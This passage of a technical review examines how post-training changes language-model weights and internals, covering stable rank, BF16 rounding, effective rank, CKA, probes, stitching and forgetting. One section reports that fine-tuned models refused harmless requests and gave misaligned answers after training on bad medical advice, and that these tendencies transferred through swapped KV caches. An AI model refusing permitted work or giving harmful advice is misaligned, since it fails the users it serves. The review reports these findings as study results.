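| DPO update | 0.966 | 0.810 | 0.536 | 0.295 | 0.053 |
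| DPO update, half-swapped | 0.967 | 0.811 | 0.537 | 0.304 | 0.055 |
| Noise | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.716 | 0.754 | 0.436 |
| Pretrained weights | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.590 | 0.537 | 0.178 |

The SFT update is more concentrated than noise. Its stable rank is 4.5 times lower because its top direction holds 4.2% of its energy, compared with 0.6% for noise. But most of the update's energy lies in a long tail of weaker directions, so by threshold count it uses 97% of the available directions, almost as many as noise (99.6%).

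Even noise has a stable rank well below the maximum. For a random matrix with m rows and n columns, it is close to

mn / (√m + √n)²

which is a quarter of the maximum for a square matrix. A reader who took 1.0 as the baseline would find structure in pure noise.

Noise is also a weak baseline, because the pretrained weights have a stable rank of 0.178, less than half that of noise, even before any fine-tuning.

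### Does alignment leave a recognisable shape?

On Qwen, the stable ranks for SFT, Wikipedia and code were too close to separate. On SmolLM2, they were 0.020 for Wikipedia, 0.025 for SFT and 0.034 for code. Repeating the SmolLM2 runs with a new seed and a new data sample changed these stable ranks by at most 0.0003, so the type of text does affect the shape of the update. But because SFT lies between the two controls, stable rank can't be used to tell which update taught the model to follow instructions.

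The controls aren't perfectly matched to SFT. Python files are long, so the code runs took about 700 optimiser steps, compared with about 1,850 for SFT. When Altaf trained on code for as many steps as SFT, the stable rank rose to 0.114 on Qwen and 0.042 on SmolLM2, which put it further from the SFT values. The SFT runs also computed the loss only on the answers, while the others computed it on every token.

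Training on text with shuffled words gave the most concentrated updates, with 21% of the energy in a single direction on SmolLM2, so concentration can't be a sign that a model has learned something orderly. Altaf tested whether the concentration arose because the update mainly made frequent words more likely, but the SFT and code updates showed the same tendency in late layers, so the cause remains unknown.

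The directions of an update carry more information about the training data than its shape does. Altaf took the 16 strongest directions of each matrix's update and measured how much they overlapped between two runs, on a scale from 0 to 1. On SmolLM2, the overlap was 0.34 to 0.51 for two runs on the same kind of text, 0.12 to 0.13 for two runs on different kinds, and 0.02 for random directions.

For DPO, even the directions didn't depend on the preferences. The real run overlapped by 0.27 with a control that had half its preferences swapped, and by 0.28 with a second real run. The real runs had learned something, since they preferred the better answer in 65% and 74% of about 190 held-out pairs, while the control was at chance. However, the learning was modest, and the result comes from one small model.

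### Released models, stage by stage

Altaf also measured thirteen pairs of released checkpoints with up to 8 billion parameters. The last three rows of the table list models specialized in code or mathematics, whose further training had no alignment content.

| Update | Size relative to the weights | Weights unchanged | Threshold count | Stable rank | Stable rank of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
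| SmolLM2-135M, base to instruct | 8.1% | 2.5% | 0.971 | 0.086 | 0.354 |
| SmolLM2-360M, base to instruct | 7.6% | 2.7% | 0.964 | 0.039 | 0.356 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, base to instruct | 6.2% | 3.1% | 0.959 | 0.075 | 0.336 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, base to instruct | 7.8% | 2.2% | 0.990 | 0.280 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base to instruct | 1.2% | 14.0% | 0.969 | 0.051 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, base to post-trained | 12.7% | 1.5% | 0.989 | 0.124 | 0.342 |
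| Qwen3-8B, base to post-trained | 8.4% | 2.1% | 0.980 | 0.082 | 0.373 |
| OLMo 2 1B, base to SFT | 9.8% | 0.0% | 0.939 | 0.080 | 0.336 |
| OLMo 2 1B, SFT to DPO | 0.4% | 38.8% | 0.908 | 0.012 | 0.336 |
| OLMo 2 1B, DPO to reinforcement learning | 0.3% | 51.6% | 0.922 | 0.013 | 0.336 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 89% | 0.2% | 0.981 | 0.194 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 92% | 0.1% | 0.987 | 0.191 | 0.432 |
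| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 156% | 0.1% | 0.990 | 0.200 | 0.432 |

Every update has a lower stable rank than noise, by a factor of 1.6 to 27. Alignment doesn't stand out on this measure either. At 0.5 billion parameters, the code specialist's update is more concentrated than that of the instruct model from the same base, but at 1.5 billion the instruct model's update is more concentrated.

In OLMo 2 1B, almost all of the change in the weights happened during SFT. That update is more than 20 times as large as either the DPO or the reinforcement learning update, though a small update can still have a large effect on behaviour. The two later updates have the lowest stable ranks in the table, but this is weak evidence that preference learning is unusually focused, because rounding in the stored weights could account for 87% of the directions in the DPO update and 97% in the reinforcement learning update.

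The main release of the base model, the obvious starting checkpoint for the OLMo comparison, turned out to be unrelated to the SFT model. The cosine between their weights was 0.00, as it would be for two networks trained from different initialisations. Altaf found the likely parent among the published intermediate checkpoints, with a cosine of 0.995. The difference between the unrelated models had a stable rank of 0.077, nearly the same as the 0.080 of the real SFT update, so Altaf could not have detected the mismatch from stable rank alone.

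### Does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning or preference tuning. This training left between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The team concluded that reinforcement learning works by updating a small subnetwork, and suggested that this might be why it preserves a model's earlier abilities better than SFT does.

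To test the idea, they repeated two training runs with every weight outside the subnetwork frozen. Both runs performed as well as full training or better. With PRIME, a reinforcement learning method, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 72.2%, compared with 69.8% for full training. 90.5% of the final weights matched those of the fully trained model.

Most of that match is automatic, because about 80% of the weights lay outside the PRIME subnetwork and neither run changed them. The 9.5% that differ would be nearly half of the weights that the second run trained. All the weights matched at a looser tolerance of 10⁻⁴, but an update of 0.4%, like the DPO stage of OLMo 2, moves a weight of 0.02 by only 8 × 10⁻⁵, which is within that tolerance.

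Mukherjee and colleagues also report that the updates reach 99.2% to 99.8% of full rank, which they take to mean that the few changed weights span almost the whole space. Random noise has about as high a rank, so this doesn't distinguish their updates from random ones.

The main objection concerns the number format in which weights are stored. Most released models use BF16, which keeps eight significant bits. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) states that rounding always removes a change to a weight w that is smaller than |w|/512, and sometimes removes one as large as |w|/256.

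For a weight near 0.02, the neighbouring BF16 values are about 0.00012 away, so the weight must move by about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. Adam, the usual optimiser, typically moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one step. The weight would therefore need about 20 steps in the same direction at 3 × 10⁻⁶, a typical learning rate for reinforcement learning, and about three at 2 × 10⁻⁵, the rate Altaf used for SFT.

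If the training software stores weights only in BF16, any step too small to change a weight's BF16 value is lost. Many programs also keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, where small steps can add up, and round it to BF16 for each computation. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that even then, each step left about 99% of BF16 values unchanged, although about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient.

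The most direct way to test whether rounding causes the sparsity is to repeat the training without rounding. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) did this with 32-bit weights. Performance was identical, but the sparsity disappeared. In Altaf's first runs, which used no reinforcement learning but stored the weights in BF16, 77% to 98% of the weights never changed.

Mukherjee and colleagues instead attribute sparse updates to training on text the model was already likely to write. They have good evidence that the data matters. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. This is compatible with the rounding explanation, because familiar text may keep the total movement small, and rounding then turns small movements into exact zeros.

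### Is there still a pattern behind the sparsity?

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept that rounding makes the updates look sparse but argue that it also hides a real tendency to update certain weights. Mukherjee's team had counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 10⁻⁵, so a weight of 0.0001 could change by almost 10% and still count as unchanged. Zhu and Zhang's team instead required the BF16 values to be identical. By that test, reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged in the models they examined, and SFT left 0.6% to 18.8%. Raising the learning rate removed most of the sparsity.

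Different training runs changed partly the same weights. Five models were trained from one checkpoint with different data and methods. In a middle layer, their sets of changed weights had a Jaccard overlap of 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. Zhu and colleagues think this happens because the geometry of the pretrained model steers reinforcement learning away from the strongest directions in each matrix. When they rotated or reordered parts of two layers without changing the model's function, the overlap fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere.

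Rounding alone could produce much of this pattern. A small weight needs a smaller step to reach the next BF16 value, and all five runs started with the same small weights. The team found that changes fell on small weights more often than expected by chance. Rotating or reordering a layer moves the small weights to new positions, so the overlap should disappear under either explanation. Comparing the updates in 32-bit weights would distinguish the two explanations, because rounding to BF16 would no longer hide small changes.

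A freezing experiment gives the geometric account more independent support. Training only the small weights and those outside the strongest directions, about 70% of the parameters, closely followed full reinforcement learning. Training only the half of the weights most associated with the strongest directions worked worst.

Zhu and colleagues also report that SFT rotates the main directions of the weight matrices and changes their singular values much more than reinforcement learning does. But by their theorems, the limits on both effects grow with the size of the update, and SFT usually makes larger updates. The comparison would need to scale both updates to the same size to show that the methods differ in more than update size.

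### Does an unchanged effective rank mean a superficial change?

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timber*, looked for evidence of superficial alignment in the full weight matrix W instead of its update. They computed the entropy effective rank of W before and after post-training for models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, and found that it hardly changed. One attention matrix in Qwen3-14B, for example, had an effective rank of 935 in both versions. They inferred that post-training largely preserves the directions learned in pretraining and is therefore superficial.

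The inference has a gap because effective rank depends only on the singular values. A matrix's singular vectors could all change while its singular values stayed fixed, and its effective rank would be the same.

Altaf found that the real post-training update changed the effective rank of W by only 0.13% in Qwen3-0.6B, which agrees with what Wu and colleagues found. To test the argument, Altaf then replaced each matrix's update with random numbers scaled to the same size. This changed the effective rank by 0.50%, which is still very small, but it severely hurt performance on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark.

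| Model | GSM8K accuracy | Change in effective rank of W |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.5% | – |
| Base plus random update, two draws | 4.1% and 4.8% | 0.50% (first draw) |
| Base plus random directions with the real singular values | 5.8% | 0.48% |
| Post-trained model | 64.5% | 0.13% |
| Post-trained model plus random update | 11.9% | – |

The base and post-trained models used different prompt formats, which may account for some of the difference between 59.5% and 64.5%. Many of the damaged models' answers also reached the length limit, but this doesn't explain the collapse in accuracy. Among finished answers, only 7% to 8% of the damaged base models' were correct, compared with 63% of the intact base model's.

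An update of a given size can therefore wreck a model or turn it into a working assistant while barely changing the effective rank of W. This removes one argument for the superficial alignment hypothesis but isn't an argument against it. Post-training could still be superficial in another sense. Across seven pairs of models, the real update moved the effective rank 1.6 to 3.8 times less than a random one. The accuracy test covers only one model and one task.

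The random update in the third row of the table has the same singular values as the real one, so the two match exactly on the Frobenius norm and all five rank measures. They differ only in their directions. No measure computed from singular values alone can therefore distinguish the update that produces a working assistant from the one that breaks the model.

Wu and colleagues also used effective rank to edit models. Their method keeps the strongest directions of ΔW, up to its effective rank, and shrinks the rest, which raised average benchmark scores by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Because ΔW has such a high effective rank, the edit leaves about 99% of its energy unchanged. Altaf found that the edit had no measurable effect on Qwen3-0.6B's GSM8K accuracy, while multiplying the whole update by about 0.75 raised it by 3.4 points. Wu and colleagues had reported a gain of 5.1 points for this model on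 GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but Altaf's estimates were all below one point. The two teams used different prompts and length limits. The test also has only 198 questions, so Altaf's results don't rule out a gain of up to three points.

### Is post-training just scaling and rotation?

He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, propose a simple law for what post-training does to weights. If the decomposition of a base matrix is W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the singular values and U and V the directions on either side, they claim that the tuned matrix is approximately

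(UQ)(αΣ)(VQ)ᵀ

Here α scales all the singular values by nearly the same factor, and Q rotates the left and right singular vectors in the same way. They conclude that post-training only reorients a space that pretraining already built.

Their main comparison is between Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and two models trained from it, one on instructions and one on long reasoning texts. As a reference they used Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has the same architecture but different pretraining, and it showed neither pattern. It is a poor null comparison for a small update because, by Altaf's measurements, it differs from the mathematics model by 156% of the size of the weights, while the base-to-instruct updates in the earlier table were between 1% and 13%. The reference shows that two very different models don't follow the law, but it doesn't show that a small random change would break it.

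A small arbitrary change can produce both patterns. Suppose W is a 2 × 2 matrix with 1 and 0.99 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and training adds 0.02 to the top right entry. The update is only 1.4% of the size of W. The singular values become 1.006 and 0.984, each a change of less than 1%, which looks like uniform scaling with α close to 1. The left singular vectors rotate by 31 degrees and the right ones by 32 degrees, which looks like a large shared rotation.

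The rotation is large because the two singular values were almost equal, so a small change to the matrix can mix their directions. To first order, the rotation of directions i and j grows with the size of the change divided by σᵢ − σⱼ. The difference between the left and right rotations grows only with the size of the change divided by σᵢ + σⱼ. Large weight matrices have many singular values close together, so a small update should often cause large rotations that are nearly the same for the left and right singular directions.

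He and Cao also tested the law by altering the tuned models. Replacing the instruction-tuned model's singular values with rescaled ones from its base model left GSM8K accuracy at about 85%, while using those from Qwen2.5-1.5B reduced it to zero. These results fit the law, but they would also occur if post-training had hardly changed the singular values.

In another test, undoing the rotation on one side of the attention matrices reduced accuracy to zero, and applying the matching rotation again restored it to 84.5%. The paper presents this as evidence that the shared rotation encodes meaning. But in the 2 × 2 example, undoing the rotation on one side changes the matrix by 55% of its size, about 40 times as much as the original update. A change that large would probably break a model regardless of what the rotation encoded.

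In the reasoning models, the scaling factor was consistently higher for the attention output matrix than for other matrices. This is harder to attribute to small changes in general than the other findings are. Adding a random update of the same size as the post-training update to each base matrix and repeating the measurements would show whether this, or any other part of the law, is specific to post-training.

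## Did training change what the model represents or how it uses it?

A tuned model may answer a question wrongly because it has lost the information it needs, or because its later layers now use that information differently. Similarity scores can't separate these cases. Suppose a one-dimensional activation is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and the next layer multiplies it by 5 to get the score for "True" over "False". If training changes the 5 to −5, every answer reverses. CKA is still 1 at both layers, because the activations are the same and the "True" over "False" scores change only in sign, which doesn't affect CKA.

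Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, explain what CKA does measure. They give every input a random target value and predict these targets from each model's activations with a linear readout. If the readout pays a penalty for large weights, its best predictions for a list of targets z are proportional to XXᵀz for one model and YYᵀz for the other. Averaged over random targets, the agreement between the two sets of predictions is

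E[ (XXᵀz) · (YYᵀz) ] = trace(XXᵀYYᵀ) = ‖YᵀX‖²

which is the numerator of CKA. A high score therefore means that an outside reader could extract much the same information from both models, on average over all possible tasks. It doesn't show what the model's own later layers extract for one particular question.

A low CKA score is no more conclusive than a high one, because *Contravariance Theory* proves that two networks can compute the same function while their CKA approaches zero. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) adds that researchers never intended CKA or Procrustes distance as evidence that two systems share a mechanism.

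### Probes, stitching and patching

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict a known property, such as whether a statement is true. If it works on new examples, the information is present in the activations, though the model may not use it. In probe transfer, researchers train the probe on one checkpoint and test it on the other. In the example above, a probe trained on the base model would get every reversed score wrong, though a new probe trained on the fine-tuned model would get them all right.

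Model stitching feeds the output of one checkpoint's lower layers into the other checkpoint's upper layers. If a model with base lower layers and tuned upper layers answers like the base model, the tuned model's different answers depend on changes in the lower layers. Activation patching between checkpoints is more selective. Researchers run one checkpoint on a prompt, save its activations at one layer, and insert them at chosen token positions while the other checkpoint processes the same prompt. Stitching is the special case in which they replace the activations at every position.

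### Two tasks, opposite effects

Laubrock used all these tools on six base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their tuned versions. One task was to judge whether a German text came from a person or an AI. The texts were 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. The other was to judge whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true. There were 748 pairs of these statements, each with one true and one false.

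The analysis used the models' next-token probabilities instead of their written answers. For authorship, the score was the log probability of "AI" minus that of "human", averaged over both orders of naming the options. The sensitivity of these scores is

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

where AUC is the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one, and z converts this chance into standard deviations of a normal distribution. An AUC of 0.5 gives a d′ of 0, 0.76 gives about 1, and 0.24 gives about −1. A general lean towards "human" lowers every score equally and leaves d′ unchanged, so a negative value means that the model ranks the texts the wrong way round.

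The table gives d′ before and after tuning, measured with the same plain prompt. For the negated statements, the highest measurable d′ is 4.54.

| Model | Chats | Newspaper | Textbooks | Negated statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.21 → −0.72 | 0.48 → −0.34 | 0.01 → −0.49 | 0.06 → 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | −0.36 → −0.81 | −0.02 → 0.07 | 1.64 → 0.68 | 1.97 → 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | −0.68 → −0.80 | −0.36 → −1.01 | 0.55 → −0.02 | 4.54 → 4.54 |
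| OLMo 2 7B | −0.07 → 0.28 | −0.14 → −0.45 | −0.12 → −0.44 | 0.80 → 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.23 → −0.70 | 0.07 → −0.07 | 0.43 → −0.04 | −0.88 → 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | −0.05 → −0.05 | 0.60 → 0.04 | 0.01 → 0.39 | 4.54 → 3.80 |

Sensitivity to authorship fell in 14 of 18 comparisons, by 0.34 on average across the six model families (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). The average is more reliable than the individual comparisons, because with three different wordings of the prompt the mean drop was still 0.29, but only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a drop with every wording. A user would often not notice the change, because in 23 of the 36 conditions the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

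Probes could recover the information from the models' activations, with a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper and 3.70 for the textbooks. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well, so the models failed to use fairly ordinary clues in the wording.

For negated statements, probes scored at or near the ceiling in every model, before and after tuning. Yet the base models of OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" almost every time, and Apertus ranked the statements backwards. SFT corrected these errors. A probe trained on simple statements without "not" suggests why the base models failed. It ranked their activations on negated statements backwards (−1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus), as if it detected only whether the city and the country belong together. After SFT, the same test gave 0.69 and 3.05, so the activations at the answer position had changed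 too, although a newly trained probe scored the same before and after.

### Was the text or the answer position different?

Probes for authorship transferred between the base and tuned models with little loss in performance at the text positions, at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, the loss reached 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, with two reservations. Most probes for the textbooks and the newspaper already had the maximum score, so only the chats properly test transfer at the text positions. In four of the six families, for at least one set of texts, even newly trained probes detected authorship less well at the last position after tuning, so some models had lost accessible information there.

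CKA was less consistent. It stayed between 0.97 and 0.999 at the text positions in OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, but fell as low as 0.42 in Gemma 3, where probes still transferred well.

### Which layers carry the change?

In the two models used for stitching, Laubrock found that the upper layers did not determine how a stitched model answers. They would have if tuning had changed only the final readout. The table gives d′ for the textbook summaries and for 300 pairs of negated statements, with the number of lower layers (out of 32) in brackets.

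| Model and task | Base | SFT | Base layers below, SFT above | SFT layers below, base above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus, authorship | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.59 (8) | −0.50 (8) |
| OLMo 2, authorship | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.01 (16) | −0.48 (6) |
| Apertus, negation | −0.87 | 4.15 | 4.15 (8), −0.94 (16) | 1.21 (8), 4.15 (12) |
| OLMo 2, negation | 0.63 | 3.20 | 3.76 (8), 0.38 (16) | – |

Putting the SFT model's early layers into the base model was enough to produce the authorship deficit, and putting the base model's early layers into the SFT model was enough to prevent it. On the chats, early base layers again removed the effect of SFT, but early SFT layers didn't produce it. The repair of negation depended mainly on layers 9 to 16.

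Some hybrids, such as Apertus at −0.50, fall outside the range of the two models they combine. On a control task with plain factual statements, the hybrids stayed close to their source models, so stitching doesn't disrupt these models in general. It may still disrupt judgements that are close to chance, as the textbook ones were.

In the patching experiments on the textbook summaries, exchanging the activations of the text had no effect from layer 14 onwards, while exchanging those at the question and answer cue that follow it transferred much or all of the difference. In the lower layers, the text positions carried roughly a quarter to two thirds of the difference in Apertus and none in OLMo 2, and the instruction before the text carried some of it in both models.

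For negation, Laubrock patched activations in four models. In all four, the positions after the statement carried the repair from about the middle layers upward, and the statement itself contributed in lower layers. Inserting the tuned model's activations for the statement alone into the base model transferred up to 82% of the repair in OLMo 2, 45% in Gemma 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. So in OLMo 2, SFT had changed how the model represents a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could already use the new representation correctly.

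These results show where the difference is at a given layer, which may not be where the model computes it. By the middle layers, the positions after a text already contain information from it, so patching those positions transfers that information too.

### Labels can set the direction

The SFT data may explain the opposite effects. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's SFT data and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement is true, but none to judge whether an AI wrote a text. To test whether such examples matter, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 added judgements of German news articles. The table gives the average d′ over three runs.

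| Added judgements | New articles of the same kind | Newspaper | Textbooks | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Authorship, correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Authorship, formal texts labelled "AI" | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Authorship, random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Topic of the text | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the model's answers on three kinds of text but pushed its answers on the chats below chance. A probe still identified the authorship of the chats about as well as in the base model (1.32, compared with 1.42), and probes transferred at the text positions with almost no loss, so the probes alone would not have revealed the change in the answers.

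The models seem to have learned cues that work for news but mislead on chats. A probe trained on news in the base model ranked the chats backwards (d′ = −0.44). Its scores for individual chats had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels.

Random labels also changed the last position considerably. On the newspaper segments, probe transfer there fell by 0.86 in d′ with random labels, 2.09 with correct labels and 0.22 with no added judgements. Yet the answers with random labels were no better than without any labels. The size of a change at the last position is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the answers.

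The experiment doesn't explain why the official SFT made OLMo 2 worse at authorship. The run without added judgements, which used about 2% of the official conversations and trained only small adapters, didn't reproduce the decline.

### Behaviours that travel with the prompt

As a language model writes, it stores a key vector and a value vector for each earlier token at every attention layer, and uses them to compute attention for new tokens. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, swapped these vectors between three instruction-tuned models and copies of them fine-tuned on 12 narrow tasks. One model processed the prompt, and the other wrote the answer from the stored vectors.

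When the original model used a fine-tuned copy's stored vectors for the prompt, it mostly picked up habits such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests, with no change to its own weights. Harmful tendencies often transferred too. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model never did on its own, but the rate rose to 4.8% when it used the fine-tuned copy's stored vectors for both the prompt and the answer. Skills such as extracting records into a fixed data format mostly did not transfer, and seem to depend on the new weights while the model writes.

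The effect was concentrated at a few tokens that were identical in every training example, especially in the system prompt and chat template. This agrees with the crosscoder results on template tokens. It may partly reflect the light training, because the copies relied less on the stored vectors with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning.

### Do late layers work on their own?

Comparisons of activations usually find the largest change in the last layers. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tested whether such late changes work without the earlier ones. The test finds the first token on which the base and tuned models disagree. Let Y(lower, upper) be the logit of the tuned model's choice minus the logit of the base model's choice, for a given combination of lower and upper layers. Then

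effect on base input = Y(base, tuned) − Y(base, base)

effect on tuned input = Y(tuned, tuned) − Y(tuned, base)

Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, replacing the base model's upper layers with the tuned model's added 0.76 logits when their input came from the base model's lower layers and 2.44 when it came from the tuned model's. The tuned upper layers had less than a third of their effect without the tuned layers below them. One of the pairs was OLMo 2 7B, from the family in which Zhao and colleagues found that CKA stayed high until the last layers. So changes to earlier layers that barely lower CKA may still determine how large an effect the later changes have.

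This isn't true of all fine-tuning. On mathematical prompts, the upper layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, added 3.43 logits on base input and 3.28 on tuned input. Zhou also trained pairs of models to give identical answers in formats such as JSON, one from ordinary instructions and the other from invented codes. In all six pairs, learning the codes made the late layers depend more on the earlier ones, so models can produce the same outputs while dividing the computation differently between layers.

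The test covers one token at a time, and testing at the first disagreement favours finding a large gap between the two effects. At randomly chosen later disagreements, the gap was 56% as large.

### Do the layers that change most matter most?

Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion parameters on sentiment classification, question answering or translation. These were task-specific runs without alignment training. The team measured change by layer with CKA and with the KL divergence between attention patterns. To find the components that matter, they used edge attribution patching, which scores each connection between components as

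| E[ ∇L · ( a(x) − a(x′) ) ] |

Here a(x) is the activation on the original input, a(x′) is the activation after masking the key words, and ∇L is the gradient of the task score L. The result estimates how much the score would change if the connection carried the activation from the masked input.

The 400 highest-scoring connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones where attention had changed most. CKA fell most in roughly the last tenth of the network. The team concludes that the size of a change is only weakly related to its importance, though the evidence is plots by layer, not a calculated correlation. The scores also describe what the tuned model needs for the task, which may include parts that already worked before training and didn't need to change. Patching between checkpoints examines the difference between the models more directly.

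Training on one task usually hurt performance on a different kind of task, and the harm was greater when the two tasks shared more of their important components. Li and colleagues then froze the shared components and repeated the training. Performance on the other task improved in all nine combinations tested, by 2% to 84% relative to ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that changes to shared components cause some of the damage. But freezing any large part of a model limits how much training can change it, and the team didn't test freezing an equal number of other components, so the benefit may not be specific to the shared ones.

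## Which measures predict lost capabilities?

Developers can't test every skill a model had before fine-tuning, so a distance that predicted forgetting would be useful. To look for one, researchers fine-tune many copies of a model on a new task, test each copy on older tasks, and check which distance from the starting checkpoint best tracks the drop in scores. Shenfeld and colleagues compared the most measures this way and found that forward KL, averaged over the new task's prompts, predicted forgetting best. Later studies have found a weaker or inconsistent relation.

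### A ranking from a toy task

The ranking comes from a small image classifier, because training hundreds of language models would have cost too much. The team first trained the network on 500 pictures of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing. In the digit task, called ParityMNIST, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so a picture of a 4 could be labeled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. The team then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothing.

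Many different output distributions solve this task perfectly, just as many different answers can satisfy a prompt. SFT imposes one of them. In one version, the network learned to label every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Reinforcement learning instead rewarded any label of the right parity. The team produced about 500 networks with each method, including checkpoints from partway through training. For each measure, they fitted a quadratic curve that predicts forgetting and computed R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve explains.

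| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Weight change, Fisher-weighted | 0.58 |
| Weight change, largest singular value | 0.58 |
| Euclidean distance between output distributions | 0.56 |
| Activation change, Euclidean | 0.55 |
| Activation change, sum of absolute differences | 0.52 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute differences | 0.34 |

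Fisher weighting gives more importance to weights that strongly affect predictions on the old task. Even though it uses this information about the old task, Fisher-weighted weight change predicted forgetting much less well than KL measured on the new task. Some networks changed a lot without forgetting, while others forgot after small changes. This fits the earlier finding that a random update no larger than a real post-training update can ruin a model.

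### What the language models add

For their main experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, a model already trained as an assistant, on mathematics problems, chemistry questions or calls to software tools. They trained dozens of models with SFT and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. They used no KL penalty with GRPO. They measured forgetting with six benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense, instruction following and programming.

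As accuracy on the new task rose, reinforcement learning barely changed scores on the old tasks, while SFT lowered them, most steeply after training on mathematics. On the chemistry questions, SFT showed the same trade-off whether the model had 3, 7 or 14 billion parameters.

For language models, the team reports an R² only for KL (0.71), so the ranking in the table remains untested on them. A fit across both methods can also look good just because reinforcement learning gives low KL and little forgetting while SFT gives high KL and a lot of forgetting, even if KL doesn't predict which SFT runs are harmful.

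At least one activation measure also distinguishes reinforcement learning from SFT. It is a version of CKA that counts only pairs of inputs that are close neighbours in both models. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, it was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, at similar accuracy on the new task. The toy ranking didn't include this measure, so the poor results for activations in that ranking apply only to simple distances.

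### Why on-policy training stays close

On-policy training uses answers that the current model has just sampled, while offline training uses fixed answers. Shenfeld and colleagues explain the advantage of on-policy training with a short lemma. Let p be the model's distribution over answers and S the set of correct ones. Sampling answers and discarding the wrong ones gives the distribution p(· | S), in which each correct answer has probability p(y)/p(S). For any distribution q that contains only correct answers,

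KL(q || p) = KL(q || p(· | S)) − ln p(S)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the first term on the right is zero only if q equals p(· | S). Filtering a model's own answers therefore gives the always-correct distribution closest to the model.

Suppose the network is given an image of a 4 and assigns a probability of 0.7 to the label 4, 0.1 to the label 0, and 0.2 to the odd labels in total. Filtering out the odd labels raises the probabilities of 4 and 0 to 0.875 and 0.125, with a KL of −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats. SFT that always teaches the label 0 is just as accurate, but its KL is −ln 0.1, or 2.30 nats.

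When the reward is simply right or wrong, each step of reinforcement learning moves the model towards the distribution of its own correct answers. The team proves that, under certain conditions, repeating this leads to the model with the smallest KL(tuned || base) among those that are always correct. Neural networks don't generally meet those conditions, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee it. The theorem also concerns reverse KL, whereas forward KL predicted lost capabilities slightly better in the toy task.

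The "oracle" test checked whether reaching a nearby solution matters more than the training algorithm. For each picture, the team calculated the closest distribution that gives only correct labels, then trained the network by SFT on labels drawn from it. This network forgot less than those trained by reinforcement learning. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a network trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

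Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in that it learns from wrong answers. To separate this effect from that of on-policy training, the team trained the language model on chemistry questions with four methods. At a given accuracy, the two on-policy methods caused less forgetting and had lower KL than the two offline ones, whether or not they used wrong answers.

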